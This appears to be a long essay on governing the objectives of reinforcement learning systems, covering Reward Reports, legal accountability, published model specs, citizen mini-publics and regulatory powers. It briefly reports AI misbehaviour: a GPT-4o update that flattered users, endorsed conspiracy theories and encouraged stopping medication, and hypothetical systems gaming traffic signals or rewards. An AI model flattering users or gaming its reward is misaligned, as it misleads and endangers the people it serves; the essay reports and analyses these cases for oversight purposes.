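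Gilbert and colleagues call this risk *regulatory capture*, a term economists normally use for a regulator that serves the industry it is supposed to control. Here it can happen without any lobbying, because the authorities find it easier to rebuild the junction around the fleet. The term fits loosely, but the worry has a precedent in the twentieth-century campaigns against jaywalking, which largely cleared pedestrians from streets they had once shared.

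*Training multiple agents* means letting several learning systems adapt to one another. The risk is Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being a reliable guide once others learn to respond to it strategically. The white paper cites as a warning the 2010 "flash crash", in which trading algorithms reacted to each other and briefly wiped about a trillion dollars off the market. Gilbert and colleagues want designers of such systems to show that several learning agents work better than a conventional method, to contain possible losses, and to tell regulators which simulated conditions they tested. They concede that current theory does not allow designers to document in advance how such agents will adapt to each other.

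Several of these cases do not involve RL. The white paper presents the flash crash as a sign of what is to come, and its main power-grid example, the 2016 South Australian blackout, came from bad weather, automatic rerouting and confused communication between companies. These cases show what tightly coupled automation can do, but are weak evidence that RL in particular will do it.

### What goes into a Reward Report

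The proposed remedy is the Reward Report, for which Gilbert and colleagues published a full template in 2023. Each report opens by stating who runs the system and since when. The designers then state what they are optimising, over what horizon, and why they preferred a learning system to a hand-written rule. They list the measures that count towards the reward and, separately, *oversight metrics*, which they monitor but do not reward. Further sections cover who is affected, how people can contest a decision, how the designers weighted the reward, where the data comes from and how they tested the system.

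The last section, on maintenance, sets a date for the next review and lists *update triggers*, events that force an earlier one. A trigger might be a safety metric crossing a threshold, or a demand for an audit from a group with the power to make one. A *change log* records each revision, the reason for it and what the designers learned.

The existing document closest to a Reward Report is the *model card*, a short description that developers publish with a trained model, giving its recommended uses, main test results and known ethical problems. A model card suits a component, such as a face detector, that engineers may build into many products, while a Reward Report covers one system in one setting. A company could issue a new model card with every update, but Gilbert and colleagues argue that readers still would not learn why the designers chose their method, what they expected of it or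 what evidence would prove them wrong.

The central entry can be very short. Researchers at the University of Minnesota have run a film-recommendation site called MovieLens since 1997, and Gilbert and colleagues wrote a report for it from the site's published history. It ranks films by

$$0.9 \cdot \text{rank}(\hat{r}) + 0.1 \cdot \text{rank}(p)$$

where $\hat{r}$ is the rating the user would probably give a film, $p$ is the number of ratings the film received in the past ten days, and "rank" puts both on a scale from 0 to 1. Before version 4.0, popularity had no weight. The researchers added it because tests showed that users were more satisfied. They also monitor logins and monthly active users, but do not optimise for either. A commercial platform might find that last entry the hardest to copy.

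For the imaginary video app, a report might look like this. Every detail is invented.

| Part of the report | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Video recommender, version 1.0, in use since 1 March; the head of recommendations answers questions |
| Objective and horizon | Total minutes each user watches over the next seven days |
| Reason | The app can measure minutes for every video, while only 2% of users answer surveys |
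| Rejected alternatives | Survey satisfaction (too few answers); minutes capped at one hour a day (cut advertising revenue by 4% in a trial) |
| Oversight metrics | Under-18s' viewing after midnight; share of plays going to new creators |
| Known failure modes | Videos that delay their ending earn more minutes |
| Recourse | Users can reset their history; creators have no appeal |
| Update triggers | A 10% rise in under-18s' viewing after midnight; any change to the reward |
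| Change log | Version 1.1, 12 May: late viewing by under-18s up 14%. Minutes after midnight no longer count for their accounts |

The fourth row would be very useful to a parent, a journalist or a judge. It shows that the company tried a milder objective and rejected it for money, which no test of the app's outputs would have revealed.

### A change log on the road, and a real chatbot

To show how a report develops, Gilbert and colleagues invented a deployment of a real research system for controlling traffic. An RL controller sends speed and lane advice to connected cars near a motorway exit between Oakland and Berkeley, to smooth stop-and-go traffic. In February, its managers extend the controlled stretch from 500 to 800 metres because the controller has earned less reward in real traffic than the simulator predicted. In April, they notice that the controller slows diesel vehicles, and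 they start monitoring diesel traffic but change nothing else. By June, residents of neighbouring Emeryville are complaining about diesel vehicles on their streets. Officials reread the log, trace the complaints to the controller and set up a task force.

The log saves the officials a long search, but it did not prevent the problem, even though the designers had drafted their first report months before launch. That counts against the white paper's emphasis on getting the specification right in advance. The 2023 paper puts more weight on revision, and describes Reward Reports as a way to remove the boundary between assessment before and after launch. Both the fault and its discovery are invented, so the example illustrates how a log ought to work but cannot show that a busy transport department would keep one.

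Gilbert and colleagues' most developed real example is BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022 and planned to improve using people's reactions. They wrote their report on it with help from Meta's team. Users could give each reply a thumbs up or down and choose a complaint such as "Rude or Inappropriate". Gilbert and colleagues warn that Meta might learn little from this feedback, because users reacted positively to only about 4% of the larger model's replies and flagged about 1% as off topic. If people respond only to the very best and worst replies, the bot could be much worse than the ratings suggest.

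Other entries are revealing because they could not be filled in properly. One lists three possible goals for the bot's learning and adds that Meta might prioritise any of them. The entry on reward details describes minimising safety risk, which fits awkwardly with the thumbs ratings listed earlier, and the entry on how Meta measures the reward is blank. Meta had not announced how often it would retrain the bot or what would make it reconsider the design, and users could do little to contest a reply beyond voting it down. By January 2023, the change log contained no changes to the bot.

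This work is useful because readers can see exactly which decisions Meta had not made or had not disclosed. It also shows how little outsiders can do on their own. Even with the developer's cooperation, the researchers could not say what the chatbot was being trained to maximise.

### Three branches of law

A record matters more if someone can use it against its author. The white paper pairs each kind of feedback with a branch of American law in which Reward Reports could be used.

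It pairs *control feedback* with antitrust because an RL designer wants a system that can steer its environment, and antitrust officials worry about a company that can steer its market. Courts often apply a "rule of reason", weighing a restriction's harm to competition against its benefits. A list of rejected designs would help courts judge whether a less restrictive design was feasible. If a self-driving fleet came to dominate a city's roads, the law might treat it as a common carrier, which has to serve everyone on fair terms.

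This pairing works for the dominant fleet and little else, because antitrust applies to a company on account of its size, whatever kind of feedback its software uses. A thermostat runs on control feedback but has no market power, and a small video app can harm its users without threatening any competitor. The white paper notes that American antitrust has for decades focused mainly on higher prices or lower quality, and a free app has no price to raise. Common carriage is also closer to utility regulation than to a competition lawsuit.

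*Behavioural feedback* corresponds to liability, the law that makes people pay for harm they cause. Under strict liability, a producer pays even if it wasn't careless. Under negligence, a claimant has to show that the producer failed to prevent foreseeable harm. Companies can plausibly say that nobody could have foreseen what a learning system would learn, but a report that describes the failure in advance removes this defence.

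Dated reports could also help a court decide whom to blame. Gilbert and colleagues imagine a fleet that learns to game the traffic signals in a residential area. The designers may have failed to document the behaviour, the city may have read about the risk and approved the fleet anyway, or the fleet's managers may have hidden the report.

This is the strongest of the three pairings because foreseeability is a central question in negligence and the report bears directly on it. A claimant must still prove an injury and its cause, which is difficult when a teenager uses five apps and also has trouble at school. Lawsuits against social media companies are now testing how difficult. Many of the harms that matter for democratic oversight, such as an extra 40-second wait at a pedestrian crossing, are too thinly spread to bring to court at all.

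Liability also gives companies a reason to keep bad records. If a plaintiff could use an engineer's note about late-night viewing as evidence, the company's lawyers will advise the engineer not to write it. A voluntary scheme will therefore have difficulty getting companies to keep candid records. A law would have to make the record compulsory, or let courts count a missing record against the company.

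The white paper pairs *exogenous feedback* with administrative law, which governs how public agencies make and justify decisions. Agencies manage roads or public health as conditions change in ways legislators did not anticipate, and a private system can change those conditions without the agency noticing. The white paper gives a hypothetical example in which officials use RL to decide when businesses should close in a pandemic. Because the officials do not understand the technical choices and the vendor does not understand public health, a Reward Report would record who made each decision.

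This makes good sense for public systems. A transport department already has to give reasons for its decisions, and a report on its signal controller would supply some. The argument is harder to apply to private systems. Gilbert and colleagues borrow three tests from the legal scholars Kate Crawford and Jason Schultz for treating a vendor's AI as an arm of the state. A court would ask whether the system performs a function that traditionally belonged only to government, whether the state pushed the company to act, or whether the two are thoroughly entangled. A contractor's traffic controller could pass, but an ordinary video recommender would fail all three, even though recommenders are among the white paper's best examples of exogenous feedback.

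The pairings are more useful as a list of places to look than as a theory. Which law applies depends mostly on who owns the system, how large the owner is and who was hurt. According to the 2023 paper, a single specification can involve all three kinds of feedback at once, which would put one system under all three branches of law. The inappropriate flow of information has no branch of its own, although privacy law seems the obvious candidate.

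### Who keeps such records today

Reward Reports seem to have found few users beyond the people who proposed them, though a company could be filling in the template privately. Hugging Face's online course introduces students to the change log in *Brief introduction to RL documentation*, but Nathan Lambert, one of the proposers, wrote that unit. On the project's website, Gilbert and colleagues invite contributions and acknowledge open questions about which systems the framework suits. The biographies there still list Lambert as about to join DeepMind for the summer of 2021, which suggests that nobody is maintaining the site closely.

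The idea also appears in work that doesn't use the name. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey of training methods, advises developers to document and version everything that shapes a reward, including grading rubrics, prompts and thresholds. Its reasons are practical, since engineers need to know why a model received a given score and a log makes later auditing easier.

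The large AI companies publish a different kind of record. Their system cards mostly report how a finished model performed in tests and what safeguards surround it, so they are closer to model cards. They can be vague about training. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives OpenAI a score of zero for disclosing how it acquires data, because the system card for its o3 and o4-mini models lists only broad sources such as public information and partners.

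OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave, comes closer to a record of objectives. It covers whose instructions take priority and which requests to refuse. OpenAI first published it in 2024 and announced a major revision in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025). *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that staff from across the company can propose changes, that public feedback has prompted many of them, and that a published target helps people tell a bug from a deliberate choice. In a commitment that would belong in any Reward Report, headed "No other objectives", OpenAI states that it intends to optimise responses for the user's benefit, and not for revenue or for time on the site that does the user no good.

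But OpenAI describes the Spec as "an interface, not an implementation". It sets out the desired behaviour but not how OpenAI trains the models, so readers do not learn what the reward models score highly or how OpenAI weights one aim against another. The Spec usually describes behaviour that OpenAI expects to reach within about three months. OpenAI gives several reasons why its models depart from the Spec, including that training can accidentally teach the wrong thing.

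Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, measured how closely models follow OpenAI's Model Spec. They wrote 596 test prompts covering 225 clauses of the Spec and had GPT-5 Thinking grade each reply from 1 to 7, counting only a 6 or 7 as compliant. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. Guo and Wolfe caution against taking the absolute scores too seriously, since the prompts are few, mostly simple and not weighted by importance. Another minor concern is that GPT-5 Thinking, the highest-scoring model, also did the grading.

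A larger limitation for oversight is that these tests examine only the model's behavior. If OpenAI gave a small weight in training to time spent on the site, replies might become slightly more likely to end with a tempting question, but each reply could still pass the tests. To check the commitment properly, an auditor would need the reward models and the records of how OpenAI chose them.

Lambert made a similar distinction in Interconnects' *OpenAI’s Model (behavior) Spec, RLHF transparency, personalization questions* when the first Model Spec came out, welcoming the document but noting that the preference data and reward models were still not public. Contracts with data suppliers often restrict the data, and companies see more risk than benefit in releasing reward models.

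Anthropic's constitution has the same limitation. It describes the character, values and conduct the company wants from its Claude models and gives reasons for them, but readers cannot tell from it what any particular training run rewarded. Both documents cover the "optimisation intent" section of a Reward Report more fully than the template calls for, but omit most of the "implementation" section.

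### Can a company be trusted to write its own record?

Any company that writes its own record can choose what to leave out. The owner of the video app has an incentive to delete the line about advertising revenue and describe its objective as "helping people find videos they love", which nobody could prove false. Honest authors also make mistakes. In the sample traffic report, Gilbert and colleagues divide an hour-long simulation into steps of 0.2 seconds and count 1,800 steps instead of 18,000. The error is harmless, but the report is meant as a template for others.

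*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a post on the forum LessWrong, demands that OpenAI officially state that its published Spec is complete and promise to keep publishing the full version. This would deal with part of the problem. An OpenAI researcher had already given an informal assurance that the published Spec was complete, but a company can drop an informal assurance without telling anyone.

Even a flattering record commits its author to something, which is the best reply to the charge of selectivity. Gilbert and colleagues call Reward Reports "design receipts". If a leaked file showed that OpenAI rewarded its chatbot for keeping people online, critics could point to a broken public commitment, and a regulator with powers over deceptive claims could quote that commitment. Had OpenAI never made it, the file would show only an unattractive but ordinary business decision.

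A record can also protect the company that wrote it, as Interconnects points out about the Model Spec. Much of the law depends on intent, so a published account of good intentions can reduce a developer's legal exposure when its model misbehaves. Whether the record helps the claimant or the defence will depend on how specific it is, because "we aim to benefit users" is much harder to prove false than "we do not reward time on site".

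There is a good argument for having legislators, rather than companies, decide what a report must contain. They could require companies to disclose the terms of the reward and their weights, the time horizon, the alternatives tested and the reasons for rejecting them, with penalties for false entries. As with audit reports, a regulator and an auditor could receive the complete version, while the public received a plainer one without the exact weights, which spammers could use to game the system. The auditor could then compare the record with the code, and would have a more definite standard to apply than a safety policy the company had written to suit itself.

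Even an honest and complete record leaves the decision with whoever wrote it. Residents could read in a Reward Report that an engineer had set the junction's $w$ at 0.4, and they could object, but the engineer would already have made the choice.

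## The case for letting the public help set the objectives

Residents who read in a Reward Report that an engineer set $w$ at 0.4 might reasonably ask why nobody consulted them first. The case for consulting them rests on four claims:

1. Choosing an objective settles a conflict between people who want different things.
2. Technical expertise cannot settle such a conflict.
3. People whom a system affects have a claim to a say in its objective.
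4. Checking the system afterwards does not give them that say.

A critic can push back on each of these. To begin with, some objectives, such as winning at chess, cause hardly any conflict.

Experts also know facts that are relevant to a choice between values. A traffic engineer may know how many people will give up and cross against the light if they have to wait 80 seconds, and nobody can choose $w$ sensibly without knowing that. This is a good reason to inform people before asking them, but such facts don't determine $w$, just as the traffic counts didn't.

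The public's claim to a say in the objectives needs its own argument, because many decisions affect people who have no right to vote on them. A bakery, for example, can stop selling rye bread without putting it to a vote of its customers. In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024) think the claim is stronger when a decision harms or benefits third parties, when those people cannot reasonably opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the expense of a democratic process. By this test, pedestrians across a city have a good claim, while users of the film site MovieLens have a weak one because they can leave.

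The imaginary video app falls somewhere between them. A libertarian would say that a teenager who dislikes the app can delete it. Ovadya and colleagues reply that switching is hard when services do not work together, and that people's choices in the moment may differ from those they would make on reflection. The app's owners might add that they have the right to set their own product's objective. One reply is that pursuing profit benefits society only if a company bears the costs it imposes on others, which generally takes effective government action. That seems right, but it also suggests that government could make companies bear those costs without asking the public directly.

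In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) argues that good audits would not make up for the public's lack of a say in setting objectives. Alignment concerns whether a system pursues the right objectives, while legitimacy concerns what gives someone the right to set them. Social media let far more people publish, but the public still objected that a handful of firms made the rules.

Abiri, though, uses "legitimacy" to mean a widespread belief that those in power exercise it rightfully, and people can believe this without having had any say. Abiri cites a study in which orderly legal procedure alone made Chinese respondents see government policies, even online censorship, as more legitimate. Acceptance is therefore the wrong test for anyone who thinks the public is *entitled* to a say. That view needs a moral premise, such as the democratic one that people are moral equals and the distribution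 of power should reflect this.

### A mini-public for the video app

In this invented example, a law requires the video app to submit its objective for under-18s to a *mini-public*, a group chosen by lottery to reflect the population.

An organisation independent of the company runs the process. It starts from a *remit*, the question the group must answer: "What should the app aim for when it chooses videos for under-18s?" If the company wrote the remit, it might ask which bedtime reminders to show, and the group would never discuss the reward function.

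The organisers invite 10,000 households at random. From those who accept, they draw 100 people who match the country's mix of ages, incomes and regions. *Position* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026), which argues for using AI to support public deliberation, reports that citizens' assemblies typically have 50 to 200 members. The second draw cannot correct for everything, since people willing to give up four weekends may differ from their neighbours in other ways. Offering pay and childcare helps to reduce this bias. The organisers also have to decide whether to include teenagers, who cannot vote but have the most at stake.

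In the *learning phase*, members read the app's Reward Report, including the entry on the one-hour cap that the company rejected to protect its advertising revenue. They question the company's engineers, a sleep researcher, creators who earn their living from the app and teenagers who like it as it is. Abiri recommends balanced briefings from opposing sides, which let each side point out what the other has left out.

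The members then deliberate in small groups, with facilitators who stop the most confident people from doing all the talking. Enríquez and colleagues cite studies in which participants in such forums learned more about the issues, moved towards more considered views and became less hostile to political opponents. These benefits to participants make a thoughtful recommendation more likely, but they do not prove that 100 people will choose a good objective for a recommender.

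After drafting and voting, the members agree on two rules. The app should get no reward when a young person watches after 11 p.m. At other times, it should aim for videos that young people are glad they watched.

Translating the rules into a specification is harder than it looks. Engineers can implement the first rule by setting the reward to zero at 11 p.m. For the second, only 2% of users answer surveys, so the engineers train a model to predict whether a viewer would be glad to have watched each video. They must then decide whether to add up these predictions or average them. Suppose one version of the app would show a teenager 40 videos a day, of which she would be glad to have watched half, while another would show her 15, of which she would be glad to have watched 80%. Adding favours the first version by 20 to 12, while averaging favours the second by 0.8 to 0.5. The members' sentence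 permits either method, but only adding rewards the app for keeping her watching.

Judges also face this difficulty. In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2026) asks whether anyone can specify in advance, in ordinary language, how a decision-maker should act in truly new situations. Courts cope partly by building up decided cases. The mini-public could do something similar if the engineers brought back both versions, with examples of what each would show, and let the members choose. Otherwise, an engineer would again make the decision alone.

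The company then has a *duty to respond*within 60 days, when it must either adopt each rule or publish its reasons for refusing. A year later, or sooner if one of the report's update triggers occurs, some of the members return for a *review*, joined by newly drawn ones. They read the change log, check how the rules affected young people's viewing, and revise the rules if necessary.

All this might take six months, so it makes more sense for a mini-public to set general aims and limits and let the engineers adjust coefficients within them. Enríquez and colleagues hope that language models can also make it cheap to include thousands more people by summarising their contributions, but warn that such summaries often underrepresent minority views.

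### Telling consultation from control

In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, an American writer on urban planning, published a *ladder of citizen participation* to describe how much power residents had over the redevelopment of their cities. On the lowest of its eight rungs, officials stage involvement to manipulate people or soothe their feelings. On the middle rungs, which Arnstein called tokenism, officials inform residents, consult them or give them a few seats on a committee. Residents have power over the result only on the top three rungs: partnership, delegated power and citizen control. *The urban right to AI* (2026) classes user surveys, one-off consultations and transparency reports as tokenism when they carry no enforceable right of influence. According to *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026), most participatory AI efforts get no higher than informing and consulting.

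Ovadya and colleagues draw on the ladder in their Democracy Levels, which describe how much of a decision an organisation has handed to a democratic process. The right-hand column applies the levels to the video app.

| Level | Role of the democratic process | At the video app |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | Managers choose the reward function |
| L1 | Informs the decision | Managers read the mini-public's advice and interpret it as they like |
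| L2 | Specifies the decision | The members' rules take effect unless managers veto them under criteria fixed in advance |
| L3 | Makes a binding decision | The company must adopt any rule that is lawful, feasible and within the remit |
| L4 | Starts automatically | Any plan to change the reward for under-18s triggers a new binding mini-public |
| L5 | Governs the process itself | Democratic bodies decide when mini-publics meet and how they work |

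The mini-public in the example would reach L2 if the law specified acceptable grounds for refusal. If the company could refuse for any reason as long as it published that reason, the process would be closer to L1. Ovadya and colleagues also place Anthropic's public drafting exercise for a chatbot at about L1.

A process can reach a high level without being democratic or wise, and binding a company to a badly made decision could be worse than asking for advice. Meta's Oversight Board is a body of outside experts whose rulings on individual posts are binding. That puts those rulings at L4, but Meta did not design the board to represent the public. Ovadya and colleagues therefore assess separately whether a process is representative, informed and hard to manipulate, whether the organisation can bind itself legally and technically, and whether the public trusts the result.

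The two scales also differ in where power comes from. The Democracy Levels start with an organisation that holds all the power and gives some away. Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, argue that Arnstein's ladder was originally a political document, in which community control required authority that residents held independently of the institution. On that view, an L3 process is still fragile if the company can cancel the next one.

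### A public constitution, and choices before training

*Public Constitutional AI* (Abiri, 2024) proposes giving the public legal authority to help set the objectives. The proposal builds on Anthropic's constitutional AI method, which trains a model by rewarding answers that fit a written list of principles. Publishing the list helps people understand what the model should do, but a company still chooses the principles. Abiri would have each country write an AI constitution and require, or strongly encourage, developers to train every frontier model used there on it.

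The drafting process is shaped like an hourglass. After a public education campaign, anyone can contribute ideas through hearings, assemblies and online consultations. A small group of experts, policymakers and representatives of interested groups then writes the text, mostly in private so that they can bargain candidly. Finally, the public debates the draft and ratifies it, by referendum or through an elected body.

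The narrow part of the hourglass is a weakness, because the people who draft the document in private have far more control over any one trade-off than the voters, who must accept or reject the whole. A principle such as "treat users fairly" also leaves most hard cases open. Abiri would send these to an AI court, where people could complain that a system had violated the constitution. If the court ruled on a lending system that turned down qualified applicants from minority neighbourhoods more often than similar white applicants, its ruling would become a precedent for training later models. Abiri doubts that developers could constantly retrain deployed models, so a ruling might help future borrowers more than the one who complained.

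The plan keeps auditing, but independent auditors would test models against the public constitution instead of a company's own standard. American courts might treat mandatory principles as compelled speech, and a small country may struggle to make a foreign developer train a model to its wishes. Abiri presents the scheme as a thought experiment and leaves both problems open. A written constitution suits chatbots better than recommenders, since someone would have to convert "treat users fairly" into coefficients for Pinterest's system.

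By the time anyone writes principles for a model, its developer has already made many other choices. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) argues for collective decisions throughout a system's development and daily operation. People would first decide whether anyone should build the system at all, then have a say in the data and its labelling, the model's architecture, the training objective, the fine-tuning, the decision to release it and the information it draws on afterwards.

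Bachmann and colleagues point out that even choices that look too technical for a public vote can affect things people have views on. Most people have no view on a model's architecture, they concede, but it affects energy use and how well anyone can explain the model's decisions. They also warn that developers can easily cite technical necessity to disregard the public. They would go beyond each person's consent to the use of their own records and let those affected decide together which kinds of data a system may use.

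Their most practical suggestion is that people agree at the outset on measures and on binding thresholds the system must meet before release. The video app's mini-public could require that under-18s do no more than 5% of their viewing after 11 p.m. An auditor could then check whether the app meets a limit that the company did not choose.

Applying the whole scheme to every system would take an enormous number of meetings, especially since Bachmann and colleagues want separate authorisation for each use of a general-purpose model. They offer a framework for analysing collective choices but leave open who exactly should take part. Combining the participants' conflicting preferences is a separate problem. The approach in Abiri's later article seems a better use of people's time because it reserves public authorship for systems that meaningfully affect speech, access to opportunities, or legal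 and administrative decisions.

### Participation after release

Even a well-informed mini-public cannot foresee everything a system will do. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) argue that research on democratic AI focuses too much on the period before release. They say that democratic consent is ongoing and that people must be able to withdraw it.

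The proposal has three parts. People who use a system or are affected by it report specific bad experiences. Someone combines the reports over time to look for patterns. Certain patterns then lead to action, such as an investigation or a return to an earlier version of the system, so the proposal does more than collect complaints.

American health officials compare the number of side effects reported after vaccination with the number they would normally expect. Later analysis of these reports helped show that the raised risk of heart inflammation after Covid-19 vaccination was concentrated in younger men. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, by contrast, passes each complaint to the bank concerned, which must respond. Academics have found worrying patterns in the bureau's complaint database, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or legislation that resulted from it.

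AI companies sometimes respond to informal reports. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and users complained online that it flattered them, endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI reversed the update about a week later. The complaints worked partly because the replies were absurd enough for people to share widely. A less dramatic fault that affected a few hundred users would probably get less attention.

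The organisation that collects the reports also matters. A developer can fix its own system quickly, but it can also ignore or hide the results. An outside group can publish the results but can't change the system. When the Mozilla Foundation collected reports from YouTube users, it found that the site had recommended a disproportionate share of the videos people regretted watching. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its recommender. In another project, ride-hailing drivers pooled their pay records, and the resulting figures led to legislation.

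Reporting gives the public a form of accountability, but only if someone has to act on the reports. It is a poor substitute for a say in the objective, because people report only the harms they notice. A teenager who happily watches videos until 3 a.m. may never file a complaint, and a pedestrian may not know that software caused the extra wait. Reports would be more useful as a trigger for reconvening the mini-public early.

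### Participation-washing

Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warn of "participation-washing", in which an organisation involves people to make a project look fair while exploiting them or ignoring what they say. They distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. People who solve picture puzzles to prove they are human are working, usually without pay or recognition, because their answers train image-recognition models. By the same reasoning, people who give a chatbot a thumbs up are working too. Consultation can be an empty formality, as when cities require workshops before approving a building project and then let experts disregard them. Participation as justice means a lasting partnership with the people affected. Sloane and colleagues doubt that this is compatible with a business that wants to sell one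 product everywhere.

When participation is work, they recommend asking for consent and offering pay. They also recommend designing each consultation for its setting and building genuine, long-term partnerships. Supporters of mini-publics have added more formal safeguards.

One safeguard is a binding commitment, made before anyone knows the result. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) notes that existing governance frameworks rarely tie community input to changes in a system, and proposes a ledger that records contributions and their influence. Another safeguard is independent convening, in which an outside organisation selects the members and runs the sessions. This helps, but a convenor that the company hires has the same conflict of interest as an auditor.

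A third safeguard is to require the institution to publish its reasons for rejecting the public's recommendations. Abiri thinks public authorship looks merely ceremonial unless the institution must adopt the recommendations or justify departing from them. If the video app had to announce that it rejected a rule to avoid losing 4% of its advertising revenue, parents and legislators would have a specific reason to challenge. But someone must be able to enforce the duty. Gaikwad and colleagues point out that North Carolina tells its agencies to notify people who may be affected by AI, but does so in a framework that expressly creates no enforceable right.

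Pandey and Saxena doubt that even legal requirements are enough. An agency that must prove it consulted people will record what fits its forms, such as attendance figures and coded comments. A request to move a camera fits those forms more easily than a demand not to install the system. They call this the *legibility trap* and trace it through 22 documents on three American cases. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, officials had settled the main choices about a child-welfare screening tool during procurement, before community engagement began. In Detroit, a fully documented process changed nothing about the police surveillance programme. Oakland's law on police surveillance technology gave residents more control, but its own campaigners immediately recognised its exception for urgent circumstances as a loophole.

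Three cases chosen for their differences cannot show how often this happens, and official documents may omit informal influence. The criticism still exposes a gap in the safeguards. A company can keep a binding promise, hire an independent convenor and publish courteous reasons for its decisions without ever letting anyone ask whether the system should exist. The remit therefore has to include rejecting the system, as it would at the first stage of the scheme Bachmann and colleagues propose.

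Participants' influence also depends on who backs them. Pandey and Saxena point to UTOPIA, an early Scandinavian project in which workers helped design the technology they would use. Their participation counted because a trade union backed it, with a legal agreement and power independent of the employer. The video app's 100 members disband after four weekends, so another body would have to hold the company to its answer.

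## The case for leaving objectives to legislatures, regulators and public owners

The video app's mini-public needed a legislature to convene it and would need a regulator or court to enforce its decision. Since these bodies can already bind a company, perhaps they should choose the objective themselves. Voters can remove legislators who choose badly, but not 100 people drawn by lot.

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich defends a version of this view in *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2022). The paper raises five objections to the call for more people to take part in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment.

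### Five objections to wider participation

Himmelreich argues that the call for wider participation rests on weak grounds because it does not answer a demand for legitimation. A state has to justify its power to its citizens because it can tax and imprison them, and a company that ranks adverts can do neither. Himmelreich also considers wider participation redundant because it overlaps with existing government structures. For example, a city with an elected council and a transport committee already has places to debate pedestrians' needs.

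Participation also takes time and money, which in Himmelreich's view leads to injustice. A single parent who works shifts would find it much harder to give up four weekends for meetings than a retired engineer would. The fourth objection is that participation is morally short-sighted and creates problems of its own. People invited to discuss teenagers' sleep will probably think hard about that but may never consider the contractors who review the app's most disturbing videos.

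Finally, Himmelreich argues that participation is the wrong kind of response to the injustices that prompt calls for it. If a bank's model turns down qualified applicants from minority neighbourhoods, those applicants need someone to enforce the law against discrimination, and taking part in a workshop will not get them a loan. Himmelreich would instead make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic.

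Defenders of participation have good replies to some of this. In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) describe eight common sceptical arguments as misconceptions, and note that people still disagree about what "democratising AI" means. The meaning matters for the objections about cost and short-sightedness, which are strong against consulting everyone about everything but much weaker against paying 100 people to study one question with expert help.

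The redundancy objection is weaker than it looks, because government may have a committee for every subject and still leave particular decisions to companies. No American agency approves the coefficients in Pinterest's reward function, so a public process for choosing them would not duplicate anything. The legitimation objection also fails for traffic signals, because they are an ordinary use of state power, but it has some force for a film site that people can easily leave.

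Publix, a German centre for journalism, argues that good collective decisions about AI need value-based input from society as well as technical expertise. This is a good reason not to leave $w$ to a government agency's engineers, but it does not show that the input must come from a new assembly. New Global Politics' *Democratizing AI* considers a fair, free and equal procedure for collective decisions central to democracy, and an elected legislature is meant to be one.

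These replies are weakest against Himmelreich's last objection, because people harmed by a system usually need a body that can order a change. Whether existing institutions can do that depends on their powers.

### Four powers over an objective

A legislature can use at least four powers over an objective, or delegate them to a regulator. The table applies each to the invented video app, whose algorithm is rewarded for minutes watched.

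| Power | Order to the video app | What the company still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Ban an objective | Do not reward minutes watched by under-18s | What to reward instead |
| Require a constraint | Keep under-18s' viewing after 11 p.m. below an average of ten minutes a week | The objective, within that limit |
| License before release | Obtain approval for the reward function before using or changing it | What to propose |
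| Order a redesign | Replace the reward function that increased late-night viewing | How to fix it, unless the order specifies this |

A ban suits an objective that nobody should pursue. The EU's AI Act prohibits AI systems that use manipulative techniques with the objective or effect of seriously distorting people's behaviour and causing them significant harm. It is sensible to cover effects too, because companies can easily replace a banned objective with a similar one. If a video app may not reward its recommender for minutes watched, it can reward it for completed videos, and when most videos last about 90 seconds, the two rewards will produce much the same recommender.

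A constraint is harder to evade because it limits a result. RL has a standard way of writing one:

$$\text{maximise } \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H}\gamma^t r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H} c_t\right] \le d$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over random outcomes, and $r_t$ is the company's reward. The term $c_t$ counts whatever the authority wants to limit, such as minutes watched after 11 p.m., and $d$ is the limit. In one common training method, engineers subtract a penalty $\lambda c_t$ from each reward and raise $\lambda$ (lambda) until the system stays within the limit.

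An authority can therefore fix either the limit or the penalty. A city that sets $w$ fixes the penalty for each second a pedestrian waits and accepts whatever waits result. If traffic doubles, pedestrians may wait much longer without any change in $w$. If the city instead capped their average wait at 60 seconds, which an auditor can check with a stopwatch, the cap would hold and drivers would absorb the extra delay.

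Constraints can also govern how people use a system's output. Rost describes how the Wisconsin Supreme Court, in *State v. Loomis*, let judges keep using a risk-scoring tool called COMPAS in sentencing but required written warnings about its limitations. It also forbade judges to let the score determine the sentence. The court set these limits even though it could not verify the tool's secret method.

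Licensing lets an authority intervene before anyone is harmed. According to Rost, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI by early 2025, 76% of them in radiology. Most run fixed algorithms. For a device that will change after sale, the maker can submit a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes the intended changes and how the maker will test them. Once the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can introduce those changes without a new application.

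A licence for an RL system could similarly fix the reward function and the limits while letting the learned policy change. But the FDA has the advantage that nearly everyone agrees a scanner should find tumours. A regulator of video apps would first have to decide what counts as good viewing.

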